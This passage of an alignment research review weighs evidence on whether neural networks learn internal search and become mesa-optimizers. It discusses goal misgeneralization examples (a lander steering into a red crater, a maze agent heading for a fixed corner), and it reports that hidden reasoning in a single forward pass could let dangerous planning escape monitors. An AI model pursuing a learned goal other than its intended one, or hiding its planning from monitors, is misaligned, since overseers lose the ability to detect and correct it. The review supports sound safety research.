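Success with shared weights supports the premises about compactness. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing as one way to bias training towards simple solutions. *Searching for Search (old)*, a working draft about how transformers might search, notes the obstacle that an ordinary transformer needs a separate copy of a repeated step in each layer.

The looped networks' success at following paths and combining facts in new ways suggests that reusable computation favours iterative procedures. But many iterative procedures, such as dead-end filling, are not search.

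The Sokoban agents show that learned search does not require great scale. DRC(3,3) formed competing plans with only 1.29 million parameters. It was designed in 2019, the year Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in future systems, and it had two of the features they singled out, memory and shared weights. This is good evidence that the right structure can substitute for size, but not that search becomes more common as networks grow.

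### The case that training does not favour search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, attacks the premises about compactness. It accepts that a search procedure is often the shortest program for a task, but points out that the shortest program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably among the shortest sorting programs.

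Training a network differs from writing a short program. The network's designers fix its computation in advance at, for example, 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training then adjusts the weights to make the best use of that computation. Any computation used to compare candidates can't be used to improve a direct response, and a shorter description saves nothing because the parameters are already there. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics.

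Many of the results fit this view. Networks repeatedly learned a shortcut where one existed, such as counting edges, filling dead ends or storing distances. When researchers removed the shortcuts and enlarged the graphs, small transformers usually failed to learn the task. A sceptic can reasonably say that search appears only when researchers work hard to produce it, and that researchers do not try to remove every shortcut from ordinary training data.

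The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as navigating randomized mazes, on the grounds that a bias towards simplicity could tip training into learning search. The path-merging transformers don't refute the essay's sceptical view, because their training graphs were designed to have few such regularities. They do suggest that search can take less computation than the essay assumes, because each layer updates every vertex's tokens anyway and can extend many partial paths without extra computation.

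The implications for mesa-optimization therefore depend on how many real tasks resemble randomized mazes. *Searching for Search (old)* gives two extremes. On a hill with a single peak, always stepping upwards reaches the top, so exploring several routes gains nothing. When reversing a cryptographic hash, a wrong guess gives no information about the other candidates, so the only option is to keep trying them. Most tasks lie between these extremes, and experiments on artificial graphs cannot show where.

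The disagreement is also partly about the word "search", which the essay uses for a process that evaluates many candidates before choosing one. In reply, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defined general search as anything that takes a description of a problem, from a broad class of problems, and returns a plan that solves it. On this definition, enumerating candidates is an inefficient way to search, and skilled people mostly work on subproblems and analogies instead. The essay's author answered that people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, so he would not call their reasoning very search-like.

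Wentworth's definition avoids much of the objection about compute. But few of the experiments test for search in his sense, because each network handles only one kind of problem.

### Replies from training and scale

The failures may come from optimization or supervision. Most of the size sweeps used one learning rate for every network, and in the ring experiments changing only the learning rate turned failure into success. On star graphs, predicting one extra token did the same.

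*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how deep a plan models could discover, using models that ranged from small transformers to pretrained language models. Each model trained on problems of one fixed depth and received a useful signal only when it carried out every hidden step correctly, so it could not work up from easier cases. The models discovered deeper plans than Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph results had suggested. But they managed fewer steps than small networks trained on a range of depths, which had reached at least 15 steps with near-perfect accuracy. The choice of training problems evidently mattered more than model size.

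If search depends on training problems that range gradually from easy to hard, ordinary training might not provide them, but it also might by accident, since the text and tasks used to train language models include easy and hard versions of many problems.

The early sweeps also used tiny models, and some evidence suggests that planning increases with size in larger ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for planning in Qwen-3 language models that were not writing out their reasoning. It counted a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused the model to produce that word. The study calls this forward planning. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to the future word.

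When the researchers steered models towards particular words in prose, both forward and backward planning increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster. In rhyming verse, the models tracked when a line was about to end and what it had to rhyme with, but even the large ones did not plan backward. These results support a link between scale and planning. They don't show that the models compared several plans and picked one, which the mesa-optimization argument depends on.

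Finally, the essay's limit of 50 sequential steps applies to a network that answers in a single pass, but architectures change. A looped network can take more steps with the same weights, and a language model that writes out its reasoning can take thousands.

### Search in written reasoning

In 2024, Alex Mallen compared search inside a model with search on the page. He gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo lists like this one:

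- A: position 2 in [3, 2, 1]
- B: position 0 in [2, 1, 3]
- C: position 1 in [2, 3, 1]

Positions count from 0, so the three values are 1, 2 and 3. The model had to name C, the option with the highest value. Calculating a value for each candidate and choosing the highest is about the simplest possible search.

Mallen tried three versions. In one, the model explained its reasoning before answering. In the other two, it had to answer with a single letter, but the instructions came before the list in one and after it in the other. If the instructions come first, the model can evaluate each option as it reads it. If they come last, it presumably has to evaluate all the options from memory within the few tokens before its answer.

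Both models did best when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, and GPT-3.5-turbo had none. Neither could do the task from memory. But GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly when it had to recall and calculate only one value from memory, so the calculation may have been the problem rather than the comparison. Mallen ran the experiment in a day, did little to tune the prompts, and did not examine the models' internals.

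The order matters because of how transformers are built. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so it can evaluate candidates in parallel if each has its own token. At a single token, it cannot run one candidate after another through the same weights, so it would need several copies of the evaluation circuit. The graph networks had the easier arrangement because the prompt listed every vertex.

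Mallen tentatively concluded that language models' search abilities would advance mainly through written reasoning. Writing meets two of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour mesa-optimization, because the text serves as memory and the model reuses the same weights to produce every token. Writing also removes the tight limit on computation that the sceptical argument relies on. Search done in writing would be easier to inspect than search inside the network, provided the text reflects how the model reaches its answer.

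Written reasoning was still fragile on some simple puzzles in late 2025. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a small grid until they are in order. Models including GPT-5-Thinking, all now several generations old, lost track of the board, made illegal moves and got stuck in loops. They kept looping even when the researchers supplied the legal moves and told them not to repeat themselves.

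Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person typically needs for tasks that a model completes half the time with no written reasoning. This measure is broader than graph search, but a correct answer does not show whether the model searched for it. In informal tests on long chains of questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed much more of this hidden step-by-step reasoning than OpenAI's Sol. Redwood Research argues that extensive hidden reasoning would make dangerous planning harder for monitors to catch.

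The strongest models of 2026 search extensively in their written reasoning, proposing approaches, testing them and abandoning those that fail. The toy sweeps cannot settle how much these models also search within each forward pass, because the sweeps used small networks trained on one artificial task, usually from random weights. Frontier models are much larger and have learned from a huge range of text and tasks. From that training, they may have picked up components of search that a small network would have to learn from scratch, or heuristics that make internal search unnecessary.

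### Goals supplied in the input

Even a clear demonstration that a network searches a graph would not show that it is a mesa-optimizer in the sense that worries Hubinger and colleagues. The network finds a route to whichever vertex the prompt names as the goal. No experiment on graph search has identified a separate objective that the network acquired in training and would pursue even when it conflicted with the goal in the prompt.

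One could say that such a network has learned the objective "reach whichever vertex the prompt marks as the goal". That would satisfy a loose reading of the definition of a mesa-optimizer, and may be why Taufeeque and colleagues called their Sokoban agent one. But this objective matches the training objective, so calling the network a mesa-optimizer adds no evidence that the two differ.

The Sokoban agent comes a little closer to pursuing an objective other than the training objective, because its internal scores for routes leave out length even though every move reduces its reward. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "approximately aligned" if its internal objective is an imperfect copy of the training objective. The agent might fit that description, if suppressing a rival route counts as scoring it. Its goal was still to get boxes onto targets, so it is far from skilfully pursuing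 a different one.

The maze project by tilmanr and colleagues, which began at the research programme AI Safety Camp, set out to study this missing part. Its members reasoned that mesa-optimization would be easier to prevent if researchers understood how models search. They chose mazes because the problem is well understood and easy to change after training. For example, if the exit is always in the top right corner during training, a network might learn to go to that corner rather than to the exit. Moving the exit would reveal the mistake.

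They also hoped to find the network's internal representation of its goal and edit it. If the network then planned a good route to the new destination, this would be strong evidence that it had a goal and used search to pursue it. They considered it fairly plausible that their models would learn heuristics instead of any systematic search, but thought those would be worth studying too.

A wrong answer on an unfamiliar maze is not enough to show that the network has a wrong goal, because its method may have stopped working, as it did on mazes with loops. An agent that went efficiently to the top right corner in every new maze would suggest a wrong goal, because it would still be able to navigate but would not be heading for the intended target.

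Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect such mismatches in complex settings. People care directly about food, pain and company, although evolution selected them for passing on their genes. Working out how each action affects one's descendants would take enormous computation, so people evolved shortcuts. Training might similarly give a network a simpler goal that usually correlates with reward. Larger capacity could reduce some of these errors by letting the network represent the intended objective more accurately, even as it makes mesa-optimizers more likely. The size sweeps measured neither effect, since they compared how well networks reached a specified goal.

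### Misaligned behaviour without search

If a network can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching, then whether networks search also matters less than the argument suggests. *Malign generalization without internal search* gives the example of a lunar lander trained with landing pads that are always red. Two flags mark the real pad, but the agent could instead learn a few fixed rules, such as steering left if red ground is to the left and descending if it is directly below. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it would steer smoothly into the crater without comparing any plans, and more information about the crater would not correct it.

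Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, drew the underlying distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process generates and evaluates candidates, while a control process steers along a single path as events unfold. A guided missile, for example, may track its target with a simple model of the world but still choose its course by a formula, without comparing routes.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applied this to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search for ways to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any learned system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether or not it searches. He argues that if the two are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same.

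He also doubts that there is a clear dividing line. Methods form a spectrum, from brute-force search to search guided by heuristics, then to methods that exploit a problem's structure, such as repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, and then to direct calculation, decision trees and finally lookup tables. The networks in the experiments are spread along much of this spectrum. The deep contrastive agents, for instance, look more like controllers, since they could reach a goal by following stored scores towards it.

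Critics questioned whether "mesa-controller" is a useful category. Richard Ngo pointed out that it seems to cover every competent policy. Demski responded by excluding entirely short-sighted systems, such as one that only tries to answer the current question, though he was unsure how to define short-sightedness.

Hubinger raised a different objection in a discussion of the lunar lander. He accepted that simple agents could fail in this way but thought, with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous would still require optimization. A searcher can devise a new plan when a situation is too unfamiliar for fixed steering rules to work.

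The deeper ant agents are a partial counterexample, since they used stored evaluations to reach goals beyond their training range. But the walls were unchanged, so this was a modest test of robustness.

Demski gives a reason to keep looking for explicit goals. If a controller has learned one bad behaviour, there is no particular reason to expect it to learn others that serve the same end. But a system that represents a goal and combines it with knowledge of the world could err in a consistent direction across many situations. On this view, the main thing to look for is a represented goal that guides behaviour, which a network could have with or without search.
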